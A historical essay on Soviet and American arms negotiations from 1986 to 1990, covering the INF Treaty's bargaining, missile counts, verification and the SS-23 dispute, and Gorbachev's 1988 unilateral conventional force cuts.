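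The February decision seems to have been a concession on a particular weapon. Soviet negotiators had not yet accepted that the larger party should generally cut more. On the evening of the announcement, Yuli Vorontsov, who now led the Soviet delegation, complained to Paul Nitze about the American proposals on strategic arms. When Nitze said the limits were equal, Vorontsov replied, "but only we are above some of these limits". Nitze pointed out that Kvitsinsky, his partner on the 1982 walk in the woods, had used the same argument about the missiles in Europe. He said it was no reason for unequal positions to stay unequal.

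### Why SDI no longer held up the deal

At Geneva and Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Reagan repeatedly that SDI could become a space weapon for a first strike on the Soviet Union. Savranskaya and Blanton find that this fear had faded among Gorbachev and his close associates by early 1987. Two leading Soviet scientists, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, did not believe the system was technically feasible. The summits had also left Gorbachev less afraid of the United States in general, and Savranskaya and Blanton think this may have mattered more than the scientists' advice.

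Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI", but he took almost a year to act on it. Early in 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow forum for a separate agreement on the missiles. The writer Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with ending Gorbachev's insistence on the package. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people, above all Yakovlev.

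Moscow still had some fear of SDI. On 28 February Vorontsov asked Nitze whether Reagan really meant to violate the ABM Treaty or was only using talk of early deployment as pressure. In September Gorbachev wrote to Reagan about the danger of "strategic offensive weapons in space". But his view of the SS-20s as a bargaining chip had probably changed. He had offered them at Reykjavik as part of a deal to limit SDI, and Reagan had refused. If SDI was also unlikely to work, Moscow was holding up a useful agreement to stop a programme that might fail anyway.

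### The Pershing II

Moscow most wanted to remove the Pershing II. In a meeting to prepare for one of the summits, Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders saw it as a weapon for decapitation, meaning an attack that kills a country's leaders and destroys their communications before they can order retaliation. Missiles fired from West Germany would arrive much sooner than those fired from the United States, leaving only minutes to detect the attack, decide whether the warning was genuine and give an order. The thousands of warheads the Soviet Union had elsewhere would be less of a deterrent if the order to use them might never come.

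Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, and Douglas MacEachin of the CIA replied that the missile had too short a range and was too inaccurate to do this. They argued that Soviet officials overestimated it on both counts. Nobody on the Soviet side, including Gorbachev, believed them. Their disbelief is understandable, since the Americans had good reason to understate what the missile could do, and even Sloan's estimate had allowed for a version with a longer range.

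Soviet negotiators acted as if the fear was genuine. The United States wanted the right to convert Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles by removing a stage. Vorontsov told Nitze that nobody could tell the difference, and that engineers could modify what remained to give the missile more range. He said this in private, where he had no public to impress, and the objection mattered only if the Soviet side cared a good deal about the missile's range.

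Whatever the Pershing II's true range, the exchange made some sense for Moscow, which would give up missiles that could not reach the United States in return for the removal of missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Gorbachev's supporters in the armed forces defended the treaty by arguing that the Americans were scrapping the missiles most likely to turn a war in Europe into a general nuclear war.

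But fear of the Pershing II can't explain the whole decision. The "walk in the woods" formula of July 1982 would have cancelled every Pershing II and let Moscow keep some of its SS-20s in Europe. Moscow turned it down, though on paper it was a much better deal than the one Gorbachev later accepted. One difference is that in 1982 the missiles were still only planned, and protests or Congress might have stopped them. By 1987 the United States had 120 in West Germany, including spares, and Moscow could remove them only through an agreement.

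### From 100 warheads to none

The Reykjavik terms would have left each side with 100 warheads. On 28 February Nitze suggested to Vorontsov that eliminating all the missiles would be simpler. Vorontsov said that this would please the Chinese, who were in range of the SS-20s in Asia. Nitze asked whether that would be too bad, and Vorontsov answered "maybe not".

On 14 April Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that he would accept the elimination of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz did not take up the offer. The Archive's editors think he may not have grasped it, probably because he had no instructions on the subject. Two days later Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 warheads and opposed a global zero. Moscow accepted global zero, originally an American idea, a few weeks before Washington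 did.

Gorbachev had a practical reason to prefer zero. At the same meeting, Shultz insisted on equality in shorter-range missiles. The United States had none deployed, but it claimed the right to build as many as the Soviet Union kept. Gorbachev tried to argue him out of this by saying that Moscow was willing to eliminate its own. Under Shultz's rule, only a ceiling of zero would have ruled out new American missiles within range of Soviet or allied territory. A larger party that accepts equal ceilings can therefore have good reason to want the lowest one, even though it must destroy more, if it fears that the smaller party will build up to any higher limit.

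NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the elimination of both classes on 12 June. On 9 July Gorbachev formally told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would accept it, including for the SS-23, a new missile his commanders wanted to keep. He acknowledged that the Soviet cuts would be disproportionate but said the aim of clearing Europe of nuclear weapons justified them. The remaining obstacle was West Germany's shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would eliminate the Pershings once the American and Soviet missiles were gone.

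### Counting the missiles

The two governments exchanged data as of 1 November 1987 in a memorandum attached to the treaty. The first five rows below come from that memorandum, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the last three come from Richter's account of what each side destroyed.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range, deployed | 470 | 429 |
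| Intermediate-range, not deployed | 356 | 260 |
| Shorter-range, deployed | 387 | 0 |
| Shorter-range, not deployed | 539 | 170 |
| *Total in the memorandum's main tables* | *1,752* | *859* |
| Intermediate-range, destroyed | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range, destroyed | 957 | 169 |
| *Total destroyed* | *1,846* | *846* |

The two sides had deployed nearly equal numbers of intermediate-range missiles, the subject of the whole dispute, with the Soviet Union having only 41 more. But the Soviet missiles carried about three times as many warheads. The memorandum's list of bases includes 405 SS-20s with three warheads each and 65 older SS-4s with one each, for a total of 1,280 warheads, compared with 429 on the American side.

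The Soviet figure is almost identical to the 1,279 warheads that Moscow would have given up under the zero option in 1982, although the mix now included more SS-20s and fewer old missiles. The American offer had changed, however. In 1982 the United States offered to cancel 572 missiles that it had yet to deploy and might never deploy, whereas in 1987 it offered to remove 429 that were already deployed.

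Most of the imbalance came from shorter-range missiles, which made up 788 of the 1,000 extra missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed. The other 212 were intermediate-range. The United States had no shorter-range missiles deployed, and the 170 it listed were old Pershing IAs in storage on American soil. If the treaty had covered only intermediate-range missiles, as Reagan first proposed in 1981, the Soviet Union would have destroyed about 1.3 missiles for every American one, instead of 2.2.

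The memorandum's totals differ from the final ones for two reasons. First, its main tables left out the SSC-X-4, a Soviet cruise missile that had been tested but never deployed. The memorandum listed 84 of these separately, and including them brings the Soviet total to 1,836. Second, on 1 July 1988, a month after the treaty entered into force, the two sides updated their figures to account for changes since November. The Soviet count of shorter-range missiles rose by 31, while the count of SSC-X-4s fell by four and that of other intermediate-range missiles fell by 17. The American count fell by 13. The final Soviet figure of 889 intermediate-range missiles therefore consists of 654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, six SS-5s and 80 SSC-X-4s. Destroying the SSC-X-4s did not reduce the force Moscow had in the field.

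In February 1988 Ligachev, Shevardnadze and Dmitry Yazov, Sokolov's successor as defence minister, had to defend these numbers at home in televised hearings. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'* reported that they were answering unidentified critics. The Soviet parliament had never publicly rejected a proposal from the party leadership, so the hearings are poor evidence of how much opposition there was.

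### Who had to cut first

The treaty gave both countries three years to destroy everything it banned. If the timetable had required each side to destroy the same share of its missiles every year, the Soviet Union would have kept its three-to-one lead in warheads until the last day. If the treaty had collapsed halfway through, the United States would have been left with the smaller force.

The negotiators used common ceilings instead. By 1 November 1990, 29 months after the treaty entered into force, each side had to be at or below 180 warheads for its deployed missiles, 171 for the missiles its deployed launchers could carry at one time, and 200 for its total stock of intermediate-range missiles, including those in storage. Both sides had to reach zero on all three counts by the end of the third year.

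Because the ceilings were the same and the starting points were not, the larger party had to cut much faster:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed warheads, November 1987 | 1,280 | 429 |
| Ceiling after 29 months | 180 | 180 |
| Required cut | 1,100 | 249 |
| Share of the starting force | 86 percent | 58 percent |

The launcher ceiling limited the Soviet Union to 57 SS-20s ready to fire. The United States could have kept all 120 of its Pershing IIs in West Germany until month 29, since each carried a single warhead, but it had reduced them to 66 by then. From that month on, the two forces were subject to the same limits, so neither side could gain much of an advantage by withdrawing.

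This protection was weaker at the start. The treaty set no ceiling on intermediate-range missiles before month 29, so Moscow could have delayed most of its cuts and kept its lead for more than two years. Instead, by Richter's figures, the Soviet Union destroyed 422 intermediate-range missiles in the first year, while the United States destroyed 164. After two years the Soviet Union had destroyed 689, or 78 percent of its required total, and the United States had destroyed 326, or 48 percent.

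The deadlines for shorter-range missiles were even tighter. Each side had to move its deployed missiles to elimination sites within 90 days and destroy the whole class within 18 months, by 1 December 1989. The treaty set no common interim ceiling because the United States had no such missiles deployed. Soviet crews blew up their 957 shorter-range missiles at a single site in Kazakhstan. They also disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them without warheads, which the treaty allowed only in the first six months.

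### Making zero checkable

Reagan said in March 1987 that verification was the most important issue still to settle. For decades the Soviet Union had treated inspection on its own territory as spying, which had helped cause the Vienna talks to fail. But in the spring of 1987, Soviet negotiators surprised the Americans by accepting inspection at any time and place. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Moscow was ready to go further than Washington wanted. The American government would have had to open its own sites on the same terms.

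A ban made the inspectors' job easier because, as Swiers explained, finding a single mobile missile would show a violation, so they did not have to count them all. But they still had to establish how many missiles there were at the start, confirm that each side destroyed them, and check that no factory was making more. The treaty had a separate procedure for each task.

In July and August 1988, teams from each side visited the other's declared sites, about 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American, to check the figures in the data exchange. Inspectors then watched as crews burned, crushed or exploded the missiles. Until May 2001, each side could also make short-notice inspections of declared sites, 20 a year at first and fewer later. The inspecting team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country and named the site only after it had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get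 the team there. This was much less than inspection anywhere, since each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find a missile hidden at an undeclared site.

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20 and was still producing the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only a few centimetres, so up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the plant and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah that had made motors for the Pershing II. In March 1989 the Soviet managers at Votkinsk refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars carrying missile stages, because the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. The American secretary of state formally complained, experts from both countries met at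 the plant for five days, and the scanner went into operation. Richter reports no further problems there.

Each side removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems from its missiles before they reached the elimination sites, and the inspectors did not verify what happened to the warheads. By the end of May 1991, American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams had carried out 230. Both countries had by then destroyed every missile they had declared.

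## The SS-23 concession and the Soviet military, 1987

The SS-23 missile, which Russians call the Oka, had a declared range below the INF Treaty's 500 km minimum, and the Soviet Union had tested it only to 400 km. Gorbachev agreed to destroy it anyway, over the objections of his defence minister and his chief of staff. Savranskaya and Blanton consider this the most controversial step in the negotiation. They write that by the autumn of 1987 it had led to the first real break between the political leadership and the armed forces.

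The army had only recently received the missile and was proud of it. The data attached to the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, list it alongside the SS-12, a larger missile in the same class:

| | SS-12 | SS-23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed, November 1987 | 220 | 167 |
| Not deployed, November 1987 | 506 | 33 |
| Later destroyed | 718 | 239 |

The last row combines Savranskaya and Blanton's figure for the SS-23 with the total for the class. Between November 1987 and the end of the destruction, the Soviet count rose by 39 for SS-23s and fell by eight for SS-12s.

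Of the deployed SS-23s, 53 were at two bases in East Germany, from which their 400 km range covered most of West Germany. Most of the others were in Soviet Belorussia. Leaving the SS-23 out of the treaty would not have changed the balance much, since the Soviet Union would have destroyed 1.9 missiles for every American one instead of 2.2. The officers who objected seem to have cared less about the number than about losing a modern weapon that they thought the treaty did not cover.

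### The talks of 13 and 14 April

Gorbachev had begun to change his position on shorter-range missiles before Shultz arrived in Moscow. At the end of March, Margaret Thatcher told him that western Europeans remembered the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and felt threatened by the Soviet forces facing them. He repeated this several times in the Politburo. On 10 April, in Prague, he proposed freezing and then cutting the shorter-range missiles.

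Shultz came to Moscow during a spying scandal at the American embassy, although the Senate had urged him not to go. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit lists the embassy affair, human rights and the missile treaty among the first day's subjects. That day, 13 April, Shevardnadze agreed in principle that the treaty would cover shorter-range missiles.

Gorbachev confirmed this on 14 April. Shultz told him that if Moscow did not count the SS-23 as having a range above 500 km, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev complained several times that the Americans kept demanding concessions and were not treating the Soviet Union as a great power. Shultz answered, "I'm weeping for you."

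Shultz summarized the result as he understood it at a meeting that evening, according to an American record published by the U.S. State Department. Any treaty would restrain the SS-12 and SS-23 worldwide, because both were easy to move. The Soviet Union could at first keep its current total, minus the missiles it withdrew from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and destroyed. The United States could build up to the same number, and later talks would settle the final level, which Gorbachev wanted to be zero. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a deputy foreign minister, objected that the two sides had not agreed on all these points. Shevardnadze said only that some questions needed more study and did not dispute that the SS-23 was included.

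Shultz's interim rule shows why Gorbachev preferred zero missiles. Applied to the deployed missiles in the November data, the rule would have left the Soviet Union with 241 and allowed the United States to go from none to 241.

### Leaving out the marshal

Akhromeyev normally attended all the talks on these missiles. According to the memoir he wrote with Kornienko, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately did not invite him to the first part of the meeting on 14 April. By the time he arrived, Gorbachev had made the concession and the conversation had moved on to strategic arms. Nobody told him about the concession. The next day's press coverage made it look as though he had attended the whole meeting.

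Shevardnadze later gave the same impression. In his memoirs, he responded to deputies from Soyuz, a hardline group in the Soviet parliament, who had attacked him over the Oka. He wrote that they should ask Akhromeyev, who "sat next to the General Secretary during the negotiations about this class of weapons," and that Gorbachev would not have made such a decision without the consent of the defence minister and the chief of staff.

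The transcripts contradict him. Only Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, represented the Soviet side while Shultz discussed shorter-range missiles, and nobody mentioned the subject after Akhromeyev came in. Savranskaya and Blanton also find that neither Akhromeyev nor Sokolov, the defence minister, had approved the final position.

The transcripts can't show that the omission was deliberate, and the main witnesses, Akhromeyev and Kornienko, had a grievance. But both commanders were already on record as strongly opposed, which gave Gorbachev a motive to leave them out. And all seven Soviet officials at that evening's meeting were diplomats, while the American delegation included a general.

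Gorbachev was hardly more open with the Politburo. On 16 April he told it that his talk with Shultz had been "good but empty", and the National Security Archive's summary of the session mentions no specific concessions on shorter-range missiles. Yet the offer was public, and the Harvard Crimson's *U.S., Soviets See Progress In Arms Talks* reported that week that he had offered to eliminate the Soviet Union's short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. Gorbachev was probably trying to avoid a formal debate that he might lose, or win only by giving something back. By the time he announced the decision to the Politburo on 9 July, NATO had accepted the idea and Sokolov was out of office.

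In January 1986 Gorbachev won the military's support for deep cuts by adopting the General Staff's own plan. He had no such plan to adopt for the SS-23, so he made the decision first and dealt with the objections afterwards.

### Sokolov and the Rust flight

Sokolov had spoken in favour of a separate missile treaty in February, but he objected to the SS-23 concession. He openly called it a "state crime" in the Central Committee building and compared it to the "destruction of the navy and the aviation" under Nikita Khrushchev, who had cut Soviet conventional forces a generation earlier.

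In late May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a single-engine Cessna across hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed in central Moscow, near Red Square. The flight embarrassed the commanders responsible for air defence and gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss them. He replaced Sokolov with Yazov, whom Savranskaya and Blanton describe as more loyal and less ambitious, and removed other senior officers who opposed the new treaty.

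It is hard to say how much this piece of luck helped the treaty. Gorbachev had already made the concession, and no one had forced him to withdraw it, but a defence minister who called it a crime could have done a lot of damage during the months of drafting that followed. Opposition continued even after he was replaced, because Akhromeyev stayed in his post and still objected to the loss of the SS-23.

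### The second zero and West Germany's missiles

Diplomats called the ban on shorter-range missiles the second zero, the first being the ban on intermediate-range ones. Western European governments found the second harder to accept. They had committed themselves to the first in 1981, when, according to Time's *Now Super Zero*, nobody thought Moscow would agree. They feared that scrapping both classes would be a step towards removing all nuclear weapons from Europe. If that happened, only American intercontinental missiles might be left to deter a Soviet invasion, and many western Europeans doubted that the United States would fire them. Gorbachev had also proposed to Shultz that the next talks cover missiles of even shorter range.

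This fear suggests that the second zero was less one-sided than it looks from the numbers. Each class of nuclear weapon removed from Europe made the Pact's larger armies somewhat more useful.

In early May, the American negotiators had been told only that Washington was examining the Soviet proposal. NATO's leaders argued over it until June, with Kohl most in favour and Thatcher most doubtful. The alliance endorsed the second zero on 12 June but left open what would happen to West Germany's own Pershing IAs.

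The US Defense Department then complicated the question by proposing to convert the Pershing IIs into single-stage, shorter-range Pershing IBs and give them to the West Germans. Moscow would have destroyed its SS-23s and still faced Pershings in West Germany. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that including the SS-23 would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings there, but he had no promise from Bonn at that point.

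Kohl promised on 26 August to scrap the Pershing IAs after Reagan, according to his memoirs, privately pleaded with him. Soviet negotiators still suspected a trick, because the United States would not commit in writing to destroy the missiles' warheads. A White House staff paper of 5 September set out the American answer, which was to keep refusing to negotiate about an ally's weapons but to assure Moscow that the United States would not put the warheads to another use. Moscow therefore got the Pershing IAs removed through a West German promise and an American assurance, both outside the treaty's main bargain.

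### How far the missile could fly

A Soviet document from later in the year weakens one possible criticism of the concession, that Gorbachev gave the SS-23 away for nothing, since its 400-km range put it legally outside the ban.

On 16 October 1987 the committee known as the Five, which settled Soviet positions on arms control, met to prepare for another visit by Shultz. Akhromeyev presented the questions of whether to give the Americans factual information about the Oka's range and what missile data to supply for the treaty. According to the background paper, which Savranskaya and Blanton found in Vitaly Kataev's papers, the missile could actually fly up to 600 km with a modification called the Oka-U. The paper's drafters recommended keeping this from the Americans and insisting on the tested range of 400 km.

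It isn't clear how much of the 600 km depended on the modification. Savranskaya and Blanton write that the designers and a small circle of top officers knew the Oka could fly further than 400 km, which suggests that the test figure understated even the standard version's range. If only the Oka-U could exceed 500 km, the missiles already in service would have been outside the ban, as the military claimed. But Moscow could have upgraded them later, and inspectors might not have been able to tell the two versions apart. Vorontsov had raised the same objection to the single-stage Pershing. The treaty avoided the problem by listing the SS-23 by name, so nobody had to prove its range.

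The American demand therefore had a sound military basis, whether or not Shultz knew this in April. The paper doesn't show that Gorbachev conceded for this reason. It dates from six months after the concession, and he may have believed at the time that he was giving up a 400-km missile. The paper is stronger evidence against Akhromeyev's position, because he knew by October at the latest that the declared range did not fully describe what the missile could do.

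The drafters also tried to get something in return for the SS-23, which Moscow had already given up. They suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range from 500 to 400 km, which would have banned the Lance-2, a planned successor to NATO's short-range Lance missile, but the limit stayed at 500 km.

### What Moscow received for 239 missiles

The United States had deployed no missiles of this class, so in direct exchange for the SS-23s Moscow received mainly an assurance that the Americans would not deploy any. How much that assurance was worth depends on how seriously one takes Shultz's threat.

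The United States would have had little difficulty building the missiles, because it had already tested the Pershing IB, which was close to the SS-23 in size. The Pershing IB was 8.1 metres long and the SS-23 was 7.5, and each weighed about four tonnes without its front section. Deploying the new missiles would have been harder, because western European governments would have had to accept them only a few years after the protests against the last ones. Moscow could have counted on those governments to refuse, but it had done much the same before 1983 and been wrong.

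A Pershing IB based in West Germany, with the same range as the SS-23, would have threatened Soviet troops in East Germany more than the Soviet Union itself. The greater risk for Moscow was that the United States could use the missile to keep its Pershing crews, launchers and production lines, and later add back the second stage. By accepting a ban on the whole class, Moscow made the removal of the Pershing II much harder to reverse.

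Moscow wanted that removal mainly because of the missile's short flight time. The Soviets estimated it at five to eight minutes, and NATO's experts at 15 to 20. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) attributes the difference to Soviet reconnaissance, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. By NATO's figures, then, Soviet leaders would have had five to ten minutes to react.

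But the removal of the Pershing II came from the treaty as a whole, and Gorbachev might have obtained it while keeping the SS-23. Reagan also wanted an agreement, and it is uncertain whether he would have abandoned it over a missile with a declared range of 400 km. If Gorbachev had held out, he might have won the lower limit that his officers suggested in October, when it was too late to trade the SS-23 for it.

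The timing also favoured Washington. In one round of talks recorded by the U.S. State Department, the two sides discussed destroying the shorter-range missiles within a year. The final treaty allowed 18 months, but by then Moscow had to give up its last SS-23, while the United States could still keep every Pershing II in West Germany.

The treaty gave Moscow no limits on missiles with ranges below 500 km, although Gorbachev had called in July for a "third zero" that would remove tactical nuclear weapons from Europe. By the spring of 1989, NATO's plans to upgrade its Lance missiles had become a problem for Moscow. When Gorbachev discussed tactical weapons with Shultz's successor, James Baker, he reminded Baker of what Shultz had insisted on "at this very table" in April 1987, according to a transcript in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

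### The military's reluctant assent

Through the summer and autumn of 1987, officers kept trying to reopen the SS-23 question. Akhromeyev recalled that the leadership blocked them by every available means. It threatened party discipline against officers who had taken part in the negotiations and criticised the concession at party meetings. By his account, the military gave way "literally a week before the Washington summit." Advisers close to him said this took six months of pressure and that some officers never signed.

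The complaints continued after the summit. On 29 December, party members in the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department met to discuss the concessions and how Gorbachev's government had handled the negotiation. The department's head, General Nikolai Chervov, had helped write the abolition plan of 1986, so these were not officers who opposed arms control on principle. Yazov, Shevardnadze and three other senior officials reported on the meeting to Gorbachev in February 1988. They were positive overall but acknowledged that the Soviet side had made significant concessions and that the ministries had communicated badly.

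Akhromeyev mainly blamed Shevardnadze, and called the affair the "first serious crack" between the foreign minister and the defence ministry. He may have found it easier to blame a minister than Gorbachev, who had confirmed the concession himself. The resentment mattered because Gorbachev still needed the General Staff to help negotiate and carry out further cuts, including those in the CFE Treaty. The General Staff worked to evade that treaty in 1990.

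## From unilateral cuts to equal ceilings on conventional arms, 1986-1990

When the Warsaw Pact proposed new talks on conventional forces in June 1986, its leaders still claimed that the two alliances were equal in strength. Three years later they had offered to cut their tanks to the same number as NATO's, which by their own count meant giving up almost 29,000 more tanks than NATO. The most surprising step was Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988, which committed the Soviet Union to large cuts before the treaty talks had begun.

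### Equal cuts from a claimed balance

The Pact's leaders met in Budapest on 10 and 11 June 1986 and appealed to NATO for cuts covering all of Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each alliance would first remove 100,000 to 150,000 men within a year or two, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Further cuts would bring the combined reduction to more than a million men, about a quarter of the two sides' forces in Europe. The units would also give up their weapons, including tactical nuclear weapons with ranges of up to 1,000 km. Western analysts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *West unsure of what to make of pact offer* thought the Pact wanted to replace the stalled Vienna troop talks with something much larger.

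An equal cut favours the larger party. The British defence secretary, George Younger, objected at once that the proposal presumed the two sides were already at parity (Hansard, 1986). The nuclear provision also suited the Pact, which had the larger armies.

Even so, the appeal gave up two positions the East had defended in Vienna. The Vienna talks covered no Soviet territory, so a division withdrawn from East Germany could have waited just across the Soviet border, but the area in the appeal included the Soviet Union's western districts. The Pact's communiqué, which Hungary sent to the United Nations with Endreffy (1986), *Lettre datée du 11 juin 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général*, also accepted on-site inspections, although Eastern negotiators in Vienna had insisted that satellites were enough.

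At the end of May 1987 the Pact's leaders met in East Berlin and adopted a new military doctrine, an official statement that the alliance would never attack first and needed only enough forces to defend itself. Gorbachev had prepared the Politburo for this change on 8 May. Soviet commanders held that Moscow had to match every NATO build-up. According to the commentary in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources*, Gorbachev replied that Western governments wanted Moscow to keep doing this because it would end in "exhaustion".

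Under the old rule, a lead in tanks was a margin of safety. The new standard, "sufficiency", made a large lead a problem if the aim was a force that could defend but not attack, because tanks were the main weapon for a surprise offensive.

The forces themselves changed little at first. In November 1987 East Germany's defence minister, Heinz Kessler, stressed the need to defend the Pact's territory at its border, a change from earlier plans for a rapid advance (Kessler 1987, *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker*). But in the spring of 1988 the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, was still reporting that the danger of war was growing and that the alliance needed more stockpiles, airstrips and airborne troops. Georgy Shakhnazarov, one of Gorbachev's aides, sarcastically attacked the report as old thinking (Shakhnazarov 1988, *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov's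 Report*).

In July 1988 Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the two alliances were more or less evenly balanced. According to an excerpt published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he added that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks, although NATO's were better. Soviet leaders therefore knew roughly how large their lead in tanks was before they decided to give it up.

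### Deciding to cut before the talks

In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, director of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' institute on the United States and Canada, sent Gorbachev a memorandum on the next steps in arms control. He recommended removing the asymmetries in Europe and cutting Soviet forces by 500,000. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) says that Moscow still thought of such cuts as its part of a mutual agreement, although Arbatov also suggested a unilateral gesture on tanks.

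By the summer it was clear that the strategic arms treaty Gorbachev wanted would have to wait for the next president, and his advisers looked for a way to keep up the pace with a new administration. On 31 October he discussed his coming speech at the United Nations with Shevardnadze, Yakovlev, Dobrynin, Chernyaev and Valentin Falin, a party official, with no military officer present.

Chernyaev's *Notes from a Meeting of the Politburo* (1988) record that Gorbachev wanted to name Moscow's unilateral cuts. Ideally, Moscow would get rid of the weapons within two years, then publish how many it had before and after. He wanted the speech to be "Fulton in reverse", after the Missouri town where Winston Churchill gave his 1946 "Iron Curtain" speech. When Shevardnadze asked whether it was time to withdraw from Hungary, Gorbachev said yes, but that they should reduce the numbers there first.

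Gorbachev took the idea to the full Politburo on 3 November, after it had finished its planned agenda. Chernyaev's diary, *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary Transcript of Politburo Conversation* (1988), describes him as clearly nervous. Gorbachev said that Soviet military policy did not match the announced doctrine. He asked how anyone could believe the doctrine was defensive when the Soviet army in East Germany had a powerful tank force and pontoon units for crossing rivers.

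He then said that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States, and that publishing this figure would destroy its new foreign policy. The army had six million people and took the best scientists and production facilities. Perestroika, his programme of economic and political reform, could not succeed if the army stayed as it was, he argued. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, added that without the cuts the government would fail to meet the next five-year plan and could not raise living standards.

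Gorbachev also warned that if the political situation in Hungary worsened, Soviet troops there would "be driven out". So a year before the Berlin Wall fell, he was already considering that some of the forces he proposed to cut might have to leave anyway.

Gorbachev said the cuts would make a great impression abroad, but that perestroika was the most important reason for them. He may have emphasized perestroika to suit his audience, since Yazov could more easily have disputed an argument about Western opinion than one about the five-year plan. But Ryzhkov, who had to deliver the plan, said the same. American intelligence analysts also thought the plan explained the timing. An assessment in CIA's *At Cold War's End* cites the lack of economic progress, growing consumer dissatisfaction and deadlines in preparing the plan for 1991 to 1995.

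According to Chernyaev's record, everyone nodded, but Gorbachev had given them no numbers. Savranskaya and Blanton think he wanted the conservatives to feel that they had taken part in the decision without letting them discuss the size of the cuts. He had handled the SS-23 concession in much the same way. The Defence Council, which oversaw the armed forces, approved the plan on 9 November. The next day Chernyaev advised Gorbachev to provide housing for the officers who would lose their posts. Gorbachev never fully did so, and Savranskaya and Blanton count the officers' resentment among the causes of the coup attempt against him in August 1991.

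### The announcement and the argument over it

Gorbachev spoke at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. The official English text, at the Marxists Internet Archive, and a second translation, Gorbachev (1988), *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, give the same figures for the cuts, which he promised to make within two years:

| | Total cut | Area | Part of the cut in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary |
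| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | 500,000 | All Soviet armed forces | 50,000 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | Soviet Union west of the Urals, and eastern Europe | 5,000 |
| Artillery | 8,500 | Same | Not stated |
| Combat aircraft | 800 | Same | Not stated |

Some summaries misstate where the tanks would come from. Savranskaya and Blanton's notes, for example, place all 10,000 in eastern Europe, but the speech promised to remove only half of them from there. The troop figure covers the whole country, not just its European part. The CIA volume lists 240,000 men from west of the Urals and 50,000 from central Europe, so at least 210,000 would come from elsewhere.

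The types of unit cut mattered as well as the numbers. Gorbachev promised to disband six tank divisions in eastern Europe and withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units. An army would need these units much more to attack across Germany than to defend itself. The remaining divisions would lose many of their tanks and become "strictly defensive".

The real troop cut was 100,000 larger than the announced 500,000. Gorbachev explained why when the Politburo discussed the speech on 27 and 28 December (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee*, 1988). The leadership had added 100,000 construction troops to the cut to settle a dispute over drafting students. Shevardnadze wanted to announce the full 600,000. Gorbachev refused because Moscow did not count construction troops as soldiers when it compared its forces with NATO's, so it could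 not easily take credit for cutting them. The data the Pact published a month later also left them out.

Shevardnadze and Yazov also disagreed about how to carry out the promise. The defence ministry's draft said that the remaining divisions would take a "more defensive" posture, which was weaker than what Gorbachev had said. It proposed "permissible" rather than maximum openness, and only about the withdrawals from eastern Europe. Shevardnadze feared that opponents would use every such detail to show that Moscow was not keeping its word. Yazov answered that he intended to remove the tank regiments from the tank divisions staying in Germany but keep their motorised regiments. He said he saw no need to reveal the entire structure. Gorbachev told the two ministers and three others to finish the text together.

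Gorbachev still wanted to keep the economic reason secret, even from the Communist Party. If he admitted that the country could not plan its economy without the cuts, he would have to explain why. The plans had military spending growing twice as fast as national income, and he expected people to say that he should cut it by three quarters. He also discussed the view, popular among American conservatives, that the Soviet Union had no choice. He found only "some grain of realism" in it, since he also had aims beyond the country's internal needs.

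The army carried out at least the first half of the cuts roughly on schedule. An American assessment published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media put the withdrawals from eastern Europe at around 50 percent complete by September 1989. That December, General Chervov said that 256,000 of the 500,000 troops had gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending*.

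These cuts left most of the Pact's lead in place. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pact would still outnumber NATO by 2.5:1 in tanks and 2.4:1 in artillery. On the Pact's own figures, the tank ratio would fall only from 1.9:1 to 1.6:1. Moscow needed either more unilateral cuts or a treaty to give up the rest of its lead.

### The Pact publishes its numbers

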